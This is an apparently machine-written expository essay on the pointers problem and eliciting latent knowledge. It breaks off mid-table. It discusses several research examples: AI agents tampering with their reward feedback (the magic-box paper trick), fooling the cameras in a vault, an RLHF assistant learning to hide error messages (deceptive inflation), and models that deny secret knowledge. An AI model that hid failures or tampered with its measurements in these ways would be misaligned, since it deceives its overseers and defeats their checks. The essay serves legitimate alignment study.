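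Revolutions in physics were also an easy test because the things people cared about still existed afterward. Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), describes a devout Christian who helps the poor and goes to church every Sunday because of the Bible, and then loses her faith. She may keep helping the poor for other reasons, but she has to rethink all her goals and may abandon some. Pärnpuu also considers an agent that has to find someone's sister and learns that there is no sister. The new model contains nothing the goal could refer to, and looking for the nearest equivalent would be a mistake.

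It can be hard to find a concept in the model even without new physics. According to Arbital, an agent can be expected to find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are made of. Engineers already deal with a mild form of this problem when they retrain a network and have to recompute a steering vector or retest a probe. Pärnpuu judged in 2016 that ontology identification was not yet a practical problem, because programmers could handle such changes by hand. That works as long as someone checks the goal each time the model changes, which becomes harder if a system revises its own model continuously while it acts.

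## What human values refer to

An AI's goal can lose its meaning when the AI changes its model, but there is an earlier mismatch because the goal starts out in a person's model of the world. When the owner of a flat asks the robot for a healthy home and a happy family, "healthy" and "happy" are concepts in her model, which differs from the robot's. Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, called this the main conceptual barrier to aligning AI with human values, except for AI that purely imitates people, which he thought had other problems.

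### The argument

Wentworth starts from the premise that people care about the state of the world, not their estimates of it. Someone whose brother disappeared ten years ago wants him to be alive and happy, and a convincing forged letter would not give her that.

His next premise is that these states are latent variables in people's own models. Eyes receive light, and the brain infers trees, cars and other people's moods from it. More data would not always make these inferences certain, since a smile can look the same whether or not the person is happy. Even a perfect reasoner could not work out the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

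The last premise is that such a variable may not correspond to anything outside the person's head. People have concepts of ghosts and perpetual motion machines, though probably neither exists. A variable may also correspond to something real that the AI's model divides up differently.

The pointers problem is to say which functions of which variables, if any, in the world or in another model correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Wentworth chose the name because people experience the latent variables as pointers to real things.

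He treats the person as an ideal Bayesian agent, who chooses the action *a* that maximises

E[*u*(*X*) | do(*a*)]

where *X* stands for the variables in the person's model and *u* is their utility function. The expectation has to come from that same model, because *u* takes the model's variables as its inputs. This puts an AI that wants to help in a dilemma. If it uses the person's model, it will predict badly wherever the model is wrong. If it uses its own model, *u* may have no inputs.

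For example, a homeowner in 1850 might believe that bad air causes cholera and want to rid his house of that air. An AI that adopted his model would air the rooms and ignore the contaminated well. An AI whose model attributed cholera to bacteria would have no variable for disease-causing air, so it could not score plans by how much of that air they removed.

The dilemma is less severe for concepts that refer to something in the world. Wentworth's example is "tree", a pattern that recurs all over the Earth. Even an alien with a very different model could notice that examining one tree gives information about others. Wentworth therefore expects part of the problem to be solvable, and wants a method that determines whether a variable corresponds to anything and, if so, what.

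### Values that nobody checks

People can value the happiness of someone they will never meet, think about or know to exist. In his own review of the post, Wentworth explains why this doesn't require an impossibly large model. A computer program can define an infinite list in a few lines and calculate an entry only when it is needed. A person's model could likewise contain rules for generating people and places, without the person ever working through them all.

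The utility function can work the same way. If *u* is a sum of terms *f*(*Xᵢ*), one for each person in the world, and a decision affects only the third person, the agent only has to compare values of *f*(*X₃*). Wentworth cares about the happiness of a random person in Mumbai, but almost nothing he does predictably affects that person, so he never has to estimate their happiness.

People may also never find out whether some of their values were satisfied. Wentworth imagines paying to have his name engraved on a plaque that a spacecraft will carry out of the solar system. He would be unhappy if someone left the name off, but he might never find out. The mathematics of expected utility allows for this because it doesn't require the agent to ever learn the actual utility.

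### Atrocities outside the picture

An AI that learns from people's judgements of outcomes receives only their estimates. In Wentworth's example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The person would hate that world, but they rank it normally unless the pictures show the killing. When they see mass graves, usually in pictures of news reports, they rank the world low. The AI may conclude that they want genocides to stay out of the news.

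For example, suppose that a distant region has a 10% risk of a massacre. One policy halves the risk and leaves reporters free to work, so a massacre would appear in the pictures 90% of the time. Another policy leaves the risk at 10% but silences the reporters, so a massacre would appear in the pictures only 5% of the time. Someone who approves the pictures unless they show mass graves will approve 95.5% of the time under the first policy and 99.5% of the time under the second, so an AI that maximises approval will silence the reporters.

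Wentworth points out that we already assume a solution to the pointers problem when we give the obvious diagnosis, that the AI optimised the person's estimate of their utility and not the utility itself. The reason is that an estimate can only be wrong if there is a true value.

If people ranked the AI's possible actions instead of pictures of the results, the AI could not gain by its choice of pictures. But people would then have to predict what each action will do. They may lack the time to think it through, or their model of the world may be wrong or have no place for the action, as a premodern thinker's would have had none for genetic engineering. Models are also usually tested on how well they predict what people will observe, but here the model must be right about the hidden things people value, and being right about them is hard even to define if they may not exist.

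### What choices reveal

An AI could instead infer values from what people do. Real people make mistakes and act against their stated preferences, which makes this difficult, but Wentworth argues that it would fail even for a perfectly rational person. In a comment on the post, he shows that any utility function over latent variables can be replaced by one over observations and actions without changing the agent's behaviour:

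*u*′(*o*, *a*) = Σ_z P(*z* | *o*, *a*) · *u*(*z*)

The new function *u*′ is the average utility of the hidden states *z*, given the observations and actions. Every plan has the same expected value under *u*′ as under *u*, so the agent makes the same choices.

Take a woman who wants her uncle abroad to be well. Without a nurse, he has a 50% chance of being well, and with one he has an 80% chance. He writes a cheerful letter 90% of the time if he is well and 20% of the time if he isn't. If his being well is worth 1, the formula gives these values:

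| | Cheerful letter | Gloomy letter | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No nurse | 0.82 | 0.11 | 0.5 |
| Nurse | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.8 |

Someone who cared nothing for the uncle, but assigned these four values to the letters, would pay as much for the nurse. But suppose an AI discovers something neither person knows, that the nurse writes the letters herself and always makes them cheerful. To serve the woman, the AI should ignore the letters and keep its estimate at 0.8, whereas to serve the other person it should keep counting each cheerful letter as 0.95.

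Hibbard's agent uses the same average to score its histories, but recomputes it from its current model. An AI that copied only the resulting scores from a person's behaviour would be stuck with whatever that person believed at the time.

A person's choices also don't show how much they value things those choices cannot affect. If a stranger's happiness adds the same amount to the utility of every option, that amount cancels when the person compares options. Someone who cares deeply about the stranger will therefore behave just as they would if they didn't care at all. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, De Font-Reaulx uses the term "the value generalization problem" for the task of predicting the rest of someone's values from the limited sample that their actions show.

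Abram Demski, an alignment researcher whose earlier posts gave Wentworth the name "pointers", discusses the problem in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021). He notes that theorems for recovering a unique utility function from choices require far more choices than anyone makes. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, requires the agent to compare every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including many that could never arise. Demski also cites Armstrong's result that a preference for simple explanations doesn't solve the problem. Someone who buys ice cream might like it and choose well, or dislike it and always choose the worst option. Both explanations fit the purchase, and the second can be nearly as simple as the first.

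However, people often work out what others want. Demski infers that people must start with some knowledge of how human behaviour relates to human values, and that an AI would need similar assumptions.

### Ghosts and depression

Wentworth's most discussed case is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. The person wants actual happy ghosts, not just the belief that ghosts are happy, so it isn't clear what an AI should do for the person if there are no ghosts.

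Several readers thought the answer was simple. One wrote that he wants ghosts to be happy if they exist, which is a sensible wish for someone who doesn't believe in them. On this view, the AI doesn't need to do anything about ghosts. Another reader suggested that the AI should do whatever would make ghosts happy if they were real.

Demski accepts that the simple version causes little trouble, so he makes the case harder. He supposes that almost everyone is honest, works hard and doesn't murder relatives because they want to please the ghosts of their ancestors. An AI could still handle this if people's beliefs already determined how they would react to learning that there are no ghosts, since it could infer the reaction and plan for it. Demski therefore adds that people would not trust their own reaction. They might keep their values and drop the explanation, or they might drop every value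 they had explained by ghosts and keep only pleasures such as beauty and dancing. They might also try to work out which values they would have had anyway. They would want help thinking this through before anyone treated their first response as their real values.

A reader objected that most people's values do not depend on a single belief, so someone who stopped believing in ghosts would still protect their family. This is probably true of most people and most beliefs. But Demski's other example concerns a concept that people use every day.

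Many psychologists, according to Demski, think depression is a set of problems that reinforce each other. People talk about it as one hidden condition that causes a range of symptoms, which is still a convenient summary. For five symptoms that are each present or absent, a model with no structure needs 31 probabilities, one fewer than the number of possible combinations. A model in which one hidden condition causes all five needs only 11, which are the probability of the condition and the probability of each symptom with and without it.

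A person who adopts the smaller model may come to value the absence of the hidden condition for its own sake. An AI that tracks every link between the symptoms doesn't need the hidden condition to summarise them, and may have no variable for it. The AI should be better at treating depressed people, but without that variable it has nothing to minimise. Convincing people that they are cured would be a bad substitute, and going back to the cruder human model would waste what the AI knows.

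Demski's solution is to ask what the person would count as success. A person can believe that someone else judges depression better than they do. Demski imagines a psychiatrist with a philosophy degree, a doctorate in psychology and a Nobel prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Most people would trust her diagnosis over their own without understanding her theory. A person could trust an AI's model in the same way. They would have to believe that its estimates track the truth about their variable, but the model would not have to contain that variable. Matching the person's own estimates would be the wrong test, because the AI could pass it by deceiving the person.

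### Whose beliefs the AI should use

Wentworth's dilemma assumes that an AI loses accuracy if it adopts a person's model. In a comment on Wentworth's post, Demski argues that the AI should adopt the person's prior beliefs along with their utility function. A perfectly Bayesian person would want exactly this, because plans based on beliefs they reject look bad to them even if the AI has their goals exactly right. In Demski's example, an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese, and someone who doesn't share that belief has no reason to want plans that depend on it.

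He also argues that this costs nothing in accuracy. Say a robot's own model gives a new paint a 90% chance of stopping mould, while the owner thinks the chance is 30%. The owner also believes that the robot recommends paints that work 90% of the time and paints that don't 10% of the time. By her own prior, the recommendation should raise her estimate to

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.79

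A robot that reasoned from her prior would reach the same figure. If she had no such confidence in the robot, the figure would stay at 30%, and Demski would regard the robot's plan to use the paint as an alignment problem, even if the robot turned out to be right about the paint.

Readers strongly resisted an earlier version of this proposal because actual human beliefs are often badly wrong. Demski replies that he means the prior people would endorse on reflection, not the one an AI could extract from their brains or behaviour. This also gives him an answer to the ghost case. People regularly discover that something they valued isn't real, and they have views about good and bad ways of coping with it. The AI should learn those views instead of imposing a general rule for translating between models.

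This reply makes the proposal more attractive but less definite. A person's behaviour also doesn't determine what they would endorse on reflection, which may depend on how they reflect and who helps them. The argument that accuracy has no downside also assumes that the person trusts good models for good reasons. A homeowner in 1850 who was certain that bad air caused disease would not have trusted a germ theorist, and an AI using his actual prior would have had to share his certainty.

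Wentworth agrees that an ideal solution requires this kind of reflection, but he doesn't think reflection makes a general method of translation unnecessary. He thinks such a method probably exists, provided it can report an error when a concept like "ghost" has no counterpart. He considers an error acceptable as long as the method doesn't return a wrong match. People would still have to decide what to do about the errors.

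Kosoy found the problem important but not very new, and close to de Blanc's. She thinks Wentworth's main omission is that people learn. A person has a prior over many models, rather than one fixed model that is either right or wrong, and their utility function has to apply to all of them. Her design with a fixed coarse model and more detailed refinements is meant to make this possible.

In a review of the post, Kosoy accepts that the AI should use the person's prior, but argues that to infer someone's prior and utility function from their behaviour, an AI has to assume that they act nearly optimally given both. If they do, Kosoy asks how an AI with the same prior and utility function could do better.

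Kosoy answers that the AI has different ways of observing and acting. Suppose the owner sees a damp patch and thinks a leaking pipe and a leaking roof are equally likely causes. She can repair only one, so she fixes the problem half the time. A robot with the same beliefs and a moisture sensor that is right 90% of the time will fix it 90% of the time.

Kosoy's formalism treats greater intelligence as access to a computer that the agent can program. An AI that starts with a person's prior can therefore be more intelligent than the person, even though it seems only better equipped. Running a program is an action and reading its result is an observation, so the AI can learn from calculations that no person could do. In effect, the computer lets it consider more hypotheses than the person can.

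The answer depends on the assumption that people act nearly optimally given what they can observe and calculate. If they often fall short, an AI can outperform them more easily by avoiding their mistakes. But it also has to distinguish their mistakes from their preferences, which is the difficulty Armstrong's result describes.

### Understanding a value and being moved by it

Another commenter on Wentworth's post thought that language had already solved much of the problem, because an advanced AI will probably understand what people mean by their words, and even what a wiser version of them would want the words to refer to. Describing a human variable in English would then be enough to find the AI's counterpart of it. The remaining task would be to make the AI care about it, which the commenter called the motivation problem.

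He illustrated the distinction with an alien who, after a long conversation, could agree completely with a person about what human happiness is and still not care about it. The alien knows what "happiness" refers to, so its failure seems different from that of a child who wants to please ghosts, because the word "ghosts" refers to nothing.

Wentworth replied that an AI can understand a request and still exploit the way people reward it. Suppose training has given an AI the goal of getting someone to press a button, and that person promises to press it in return for a fusion power plant design. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with harmful side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button. Even if the right variable exists somewhere in the AI, people have to be able to identify it, or refer to it in some other way, before they can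 build a training signal from it.

The commenter thought this stretched the word "pointer" too far. One alien might obey any command it understood, while others might need rewards, brain surgery or thousands of years of selective breeding. If a pointer is whatever gets an alien to do what people mean, each alien would need a different kind of pointer. Wentworth answered that the commands, the rewards, the choice of neurons and the breeding criteria must all single out what people want and nothing else. He regards that as the pointers problem, and getting a system to follow a correct specification as a separate problem.

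The two disagree less than the exchange suggests. Both accept that an AI can understand a goal without being motivated to pursue it, and they differ mainly on whether specifying the goal is finished once the AI understands it. AI researchers often call specifying the goal outer alignment, and *The pointers problem distilled* treats the pointers problem as another name for it. Wentworth thinks the pointers problem and outer alignment are mostly the same, while Demski sees the pointers problem as one view of outer alignment.

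Other readers questioned whether an AI would understand people's words in the required sense. One noted that an AI's concept of a fusion plant might be the most efficient way to achieve fusion, while people's concept includes safety precautions. He compared this to the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that successive theories in physics use the same word, such as "gravity", for different things. Another separated two meanings of "understands what I mean". The AI's concept might refer to the same things in the world as the person's, or the AI might just be very good at predicting how the person will react to the word. A more capable AI would clearly predict reactions better, but it takes a further argument to show that its concepts would refer to the same things as the person's.

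### What language models' answers show

Language models made this dispute more concrete. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) wrote that people would soon be able to ask a model that handles both text and images whether an outcome was good or bad, and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He claimed that this arguably solved the problem of creating a function to put into the machine, and that MIRI's researchers had expected this step to be hard. He did not claim that it solved the later step of making an AI care about good outcomes.

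Barnett also distinguishes having such a function from having an AI that understands human values. An AI that understood them perfectly could still lie about them or refuse to answer, whereas a function gives a usable value for each outcome. He therefore took GPT-4's willingness to answer questions about right and wrong as evidence of more than understanding.

Yudkowsky, whom Barnett was criticising, replied that his argument had been about what people would have to get into an AI's preferences. His essay on wishes describes someone who wishes to save their mother but leaves out much of what they want. He said its point was that a wish contains a great deal that the person doesn't state, and that the AI has to want all of it. A model that can list the unstated parts when asked doesn't show that anyone can make an AI want them. Another reply to Barnett estimated that choosing something worth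 optimising for was less than a fifth of the alignment problem.

The two sides also disagree about how good the function has to be. A critic could say that human-level moral judgement was never enough, because a powerful optimiser would find the outcomes that the function misjudges. Barnett calls this standard unreasonable and inconsistent with the one MIRI's own essays implied. The robot experiment with the cabinet drawers gives the critic's argument some support, since training on a mostly reliable reward model made the robot open the wrong drawer more often.

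Barnett's argument is persuasive on one part of the problem. Researchers once didn't know how to write down even a rough standard for judging outcomes, and a language model now provides one that covers a very wide range of cases. Barnett and his critics both distinguish between knowing a value and acting on it, and the tests in which models condemned cheating and then cheated fit that distinction.

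The pointers problem concerns a further gap, between a description of an outcome and the outcome itself. A language model judges what someone gives it to read or look at. Even if it judged the pictures from the distant region exactly as a thoughtful person would, it would prefer the policy that silenced the reporters, as the person did. The world model of the AI that made the plan might predict the massacre, but the judge can take the massacre into account only if the description includes that prediction.

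## Pointing at the thing and not at the evidence for it

Designers could try to train an AI to take into account facts that it predicts but its judge cannot see, such as the massacre in the distant region. But people can label training examples reliably only when they can tell what happened, and in those examples the visible evidence matches the facts.

Suppose the robot's owner rates the bedroom every evening by looking at a camera picture. On all 200 evenings so far, the picture was tidy exactly when the room was clean. "She wants a clean room" and "she wants a tidy picture" both fit all 200 ratings. Under Bayes' rule, the robot multiplies its odds between the two explanations by the ratio of the ratings' probability under one to their probability under the other. That ratio is 1, so the odds are the same as before the first evening, and another 200,000 evenings like these would not change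 them.

### A reward and what it reports

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) analyses an idealised agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. If people send it a large reward to show that something about the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and "no observation can refute that".

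Their illustration is a "magic box" that displays a number for how well things are going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as a reward. The agent can explain its past rewards as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, the researchers' summary in The Conversation, describes how the agent could test these explanations by putting a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Afterwards it remembers a reward that matched the paper, so it drops the box explanation and starts to maximise the number the camera sees.

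The test can have only one result, because every reward reaches the agent through the camera. The designers care about what the box shows, but they cannot send a reward that matches it when the camera records something else.

An agent can have reason to test the camera explanation even if it thinks that explanation is unlikely. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.6 a day for cleaning and has 100 days left. A day spent on the paper trick yields 1 if the camera explanation is right and 0 otherwise. If the robot gives that explanation a 10% chance, testing it for a day lowers the expected reward for that day by 0.5. But the test also gives the robot a 10% chance of getting an extra 0.4 on each of the other 99 days, which adds about 4 to its expected total.

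Hibbard's agent also learned by experiment that a variable and its sensor reading were separate, but it used the designers' description to choose between them. An agent that learns its goal from rewards has no such description, and the rewards favour the sensor reading.

Cohen and colleagues assume an agent that forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, takes the camera explanation seriously and plans experiments. A trained network may do none of this, so Turner's objection applies here too. They also discuss several ways to avoid the problem, including building agents that plan only for the short term, imitate people or avoid risk, but they raise concerns about each.

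In a 2016 research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Jessica Taylor and colleagues at MIRI had asked the general question of how to build systems that pursue "environmental goals", which concern the state of the environment and not the system's sensory data. Designers who want to teach such a goal by example face the same difficulty as with the box, because every example reaches the system through its sensors.

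### The vault and its diamond

The system's model of the world may contain facts that the sensors miss. The Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how people could train a system to tell them such facts.

In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A network called the predictor takes the camera's video so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate predicted videos, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video that network rates highest. This is current-RF optimisation, which doesn't stop the AI from tampering with inputs such as the video.

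Some of the plans the search finds will be too complicated for people to follow. One might replace the diamond with a fake, and another might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. In both cases, the predicted video would look the same as if the diamond were safe.

Christiano and colleagues recommend extra cameras, which would make this harder, but they don't want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool every camera, and people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from their own AI. Sending someone to inspect the vault has the same weakness, since the AI could incapacitate that person and write the report itself.

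However, if the predictor correctly forecasts what the camera will show after the tampering, its internal state must reflect the tampering in some way. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the reporter answers "no", people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

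The obvious way to train the reporter is on cases that people understand. A weak AI could operate the vault, sometimes tampering with the camera so clumsily that anyone would notice. People would label what happened, and the designers would hope that the reporter also answers truthfully about plans that nobody can follow.

### The direct translator and the human simulator

To see what such a reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the people each use a Bayesian network to model the world. The predictor's network might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while a person's might have just one for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "out of the country".

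A **direct translator** computes the person's variables from the predictor's. It finds where the predictor places the diamond and answers whether that location is inside the vault. A **human simulator** takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, and answers with what a person who saw them would believe.

| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator | A person's label |
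|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | "Safe" | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| A thief takes it in view of the camera | "Stolen" | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture | "Stolen" | "Safe" | "Safe" |

The training data contain only cases like those in the top two rows, so both reporters get perfect scores. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 examples, the human simulator scores higher, because it can predict the mistakes, while the direct translator is penalised for answering correctly. Adding cases like the one in the bottom row would also favour the human simulator, since people would label them wrongly.

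Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training. An AI that relied on a human simulator would again have a reason to tamper with any sensor that people trust.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that it cannot state precisely what the translating functions should do, or why such functions should exist. This is the pointers problem again. The paper therefore restricts itself to clear cases. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has stolen it. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms with new carbon atoms one by one over many years, it is less clear whether the diamond has been stolen, and the reporter isn't required to give the right answer.

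### Remedies and counterexamples

The report proceeds as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a plausible, though not necessarily likely, world in which it fails. Christiano and colleagues want a method that keeps working however capable AI becomes, because they fear that methods tested on weaker systems could fail before anyone has time to replace them.

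One proposal for getting better labels is to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could find. The operator uses flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitated the observer would now give wrong answers in training.

The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful person who checks all 100 flaws. Its answers match the operator's labels, but it still relies on human concepts. A more capable AI might corrupt the camera's memory using a fact about transistors that no person knows, and this reporter would report no problem.

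The builder could then use AI assistants to teach people more science so they can label harder cases. But a network may learn to predict something far more easily than anyone can learn to explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why. The second system could cost much more to train. The predictor could therefore stay ahead of what people understand, unless the builder spent far more on the assistants than on the predictor.

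When the labels don't distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, the builder can also try penalising complex reporters during training. This might favour the translator, which needs only a rule for each concept, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think.

Suppose a human simulator takes 10 million parameters and a translator for a small predictor takes one million. The penalty then selects the translator. But the simulator's size depends only on the people it simulates, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. If the predictor represents the vault as fields and particles, translating its state into "diamond" might take 100 million parameters, and the penalty would select the simulator.

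**A penalty on computation.** A human simulator needs the predicted video, which the predictor computes last, while the translator can detect the theft from values computed earlier. The builder could therefore penalize the reporter for both its own computation and all the computation needed to produce the values it reads.

The breaker imagines a robber who first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is still uncertain whether the robber will take it. A reporter that answers "safe" as soon as it can show either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so can therefore stop sooner than one that has to determine whether the diamond will be safe. The penalty rewards this shortcut if it ever saves time in training.

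None of the report's proposals passed its worst-case test, although Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a penalty on computation, combined with cleverly chosen data, would work. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues accept that training on easy questions might produce honest answers to hard ones.

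### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Training a system to answer questions can produce a human simulator. A similar problem arises when people only say which of two outcomes they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, fits a reward function to such comparisons and trains the model to score well on it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does when people see only part of what happened.

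Let *G*(*s*) be the true value of a sequence of events *s*. The evaluator sees an observation *O*(*s*) and gives each sequence *s*′ that might have produced it a probability *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)). The evaluator's estimate is then

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) · *G*(*s*′), summed over the sequences *s*′

The evaluator's choices are partly random but more often favour the option with the higher estimate. If the observation depends only on what happened, RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns *G*_obs, up to a constant, and trains the agent to maximise *G*_obs instead of *G*.

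One of their examples is an assistant that installs graphics software while the user watches a log. The assistant can add a command that hides error messages. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that a working installation is worth 2, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and no attempt 0. A user who sees an empty log thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it never tried.

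The user therefore values an empty log at 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 0, or −0.4. Installing openly has a true average value of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1), or 0.5, and the user's estimates have the same average. Hiding errors has a true average value of 0, but the user's estimates average 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−0.4), or 0.8, so training favours hiding them. With these values, training would favour installing openly only if the user put the chance of a hidden failure above 50%.

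Lang and colleagues call this **deceptive inflation**. Compared with the best policy, the agent makes the evaluator overestimate it more on average, and it gets a higher *G*_obs as a result.

Too much suspicion causes a different failure. Suppose a package always installs correctly and the log normally records only errors. The user would rather not read a long report, so a silent installation is worth 2 and one with a report is worth 1.5. If the user takes silence to mean a 30% chance that the installation succeeded and a 70% chance that the agent never tried it, a silent installation looks worth only 0.6, so training favours installing with a report. Lang and colleagues use the term **overjustification** for cases like this, where the agent reduces the evaluator's underestimate but achieves less. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the weekly meeting describing last week's work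 and leaves no time to plan the next steps.

The paper's main theorem concerns a policy that is best according to the evaluator's estimates but not in reality. Compared with a truly optimal policy that the estimates rank lower, this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. It does not require the agent to intend to deceive anyone.

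### Allowing for what the evaluator believes

If the designers knew the evaluator's beliefs *B*, they could try to infer the true values from the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that several answers may still fit the feedback. Any change to *G* that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator sees, does not change the feedback.

In the graphics example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant turned error messages off. If the user thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only the average of their values. The true values might be 2 and 2, but −8 for a success with error messages on and 12 for a success with them off would fit the feedback equally well. An agent that learned the second pair of values would always hide errors, even though the designers had described the user's beliefs correctly.

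Sometimes no such ambiguity remains, as in the example with the long report. In that case, Lang and colleagues prove that small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred values.

They also tested both examples with a simulated evaluator in four settings. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, but it did in three settings when they built the evaluator's beliefs into the learning. They attribute the failure in the fourth to remaining ambiguity, and one of the successes to luck, because their theory predicted ambiguity there too. The simulated evaluator lacked facts about what had happened, but the experimenters knew those facts and had written the evaluator's beliefs themselves.

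Real people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suppose instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a floor is clean. Each feature *i* has a weight *wᵢ*, an actual strength *xᵢ* and a strength *bᵢ* that the evaluator believes it has:

true value = Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *xᵢ*

rating = Σᵢ *wᵢ* · *bᵢ*

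Suppose the owner sees a photo of the bedroom, believes that the floor is clean and everything is put away, and rates it 10. She rates a second photo 7, believing that the floor is clean but things are lying about. Her weights must be 7 for a clean floor and 3 for putting things away. If the robot had hidden the dirt under a rug before the first photo, that outcome was really worth 3, and the designers can correct her rating without asking her to judge the room again.

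If every photo showed either both features or neither, we could learn from the ratings only that the weights add up to 10, so a clean floor could be worth all 10 or nothing. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the linear span of the evaluator's beliefs, across all the observations, includes every combination of features that can occur.

Designers don't have a list of anyone's features, so Lang and Forré look for a substitute. They prove that a richer set of features is enough if a linear map turns it into the person's features in a way that fits the person's beliefs. They suggest that the internal representations of large pretrained models might provide such a set, but they have not tested this. Even with the right weights, designers would need the actual strengths *xᵢ* to score a new plan. If only the AI knows there is dirt under the rug, the designers have to get that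 fact from the AI.

### Experiments on reading out what a model knows

People have rewarded appearances in practice. Lang and Forré describe an early case in which evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. The evaluators didn't know whether the hand had grasped the ball, but the experimenters could have checked in the simulator. For tests in which models alter their own scoring code, a further question is whether anyone could have learned about the tampering from the model itself.

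Several experiments show that a model's activations can contain a correct answer that its output does not. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" language models, which answer wrongly in some contexts. Linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a model's activations, could recover the correct answers even when the outputs were wrong. But the researchers already knew the correct answers, so this work did not test whether probes can find answers that people can't check.

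In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced a test closer to the vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. Each example comes with several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all the measurements are favourable, a detector has to decide whether the outcome really occurred or something tampered with the measurements. Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets but left room for improvement. As in the vault, tampering could make the training labels wrong, but the researchers had built the datasets and knew what had happened in each example.

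Other researchers give a model a secret and then try to extract it. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompt. They recovered it by questioning the model and by examining its activations. One tool they used was the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into the words the network would produce if it stopped there.

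*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) extends this to three families of models that use a fact but deny knowing it. Models in one family write replies that fit a female user, but say they don't know the user's gender when asked. A language model acting as an auditor tries to guess the secret using different techniques. In every setting, the techniques that worked best involved writing the first words of the model's reply and letting the model continue. Tools that read activations also helped consistently, but less.

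In both studies, the researchers chose the secret and the auditor did not know it. The secrets were ordinary human concepts, a word or a person's gender. A model that can finish a sentence with its secret already has it in a form close to words. Christiano and colleagues were worried about a predictor that represents a theft in terms no person has ever used. Having that predictor finish a sentence might only produce what a person would say.

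*Split Personality Training* describes a different approach: training an additional persona within the model to report information the model has. The persona has direct access to the model's internal states, whereas other methods train a separate network to interpret them.

Researchers have studied labellers who really know less than the system by using a weak model in place of the human. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) discusses one such experiment by Burns and colleagues (2023). A stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels corrected some of the weaker model's mistakes without seeing the true answers, but copied others. The labeller lacked knowledge, but the researchers had the true answers and used them to score the result.

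Harris and colleagues try to reduce how often a model copies its evaluator's systematic mistakes, and they present their method as an approach to eliciting latent knowledge. During training, each prompt describes how reliable the evaluator is. When the model is in use, the prompt describes a more reliable evaluator than any described in training. If the model has learned how its answers should depend on the evaluator, it may give the answers that a reliable evaluator would reward.

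They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. Each prompt gave the model a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer to accept or reject. The reward was 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* for accepting one, where *s* measured how easily the evaluator was misled. In training, *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If its values are spread evenly, their average is 1, so a model without information about *s* can't raise its average reward by rejecting wrong answers. In the test, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be misled.

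| Training | Rate of accepting wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No description of the evaluator | 47.9% | 51.5% |
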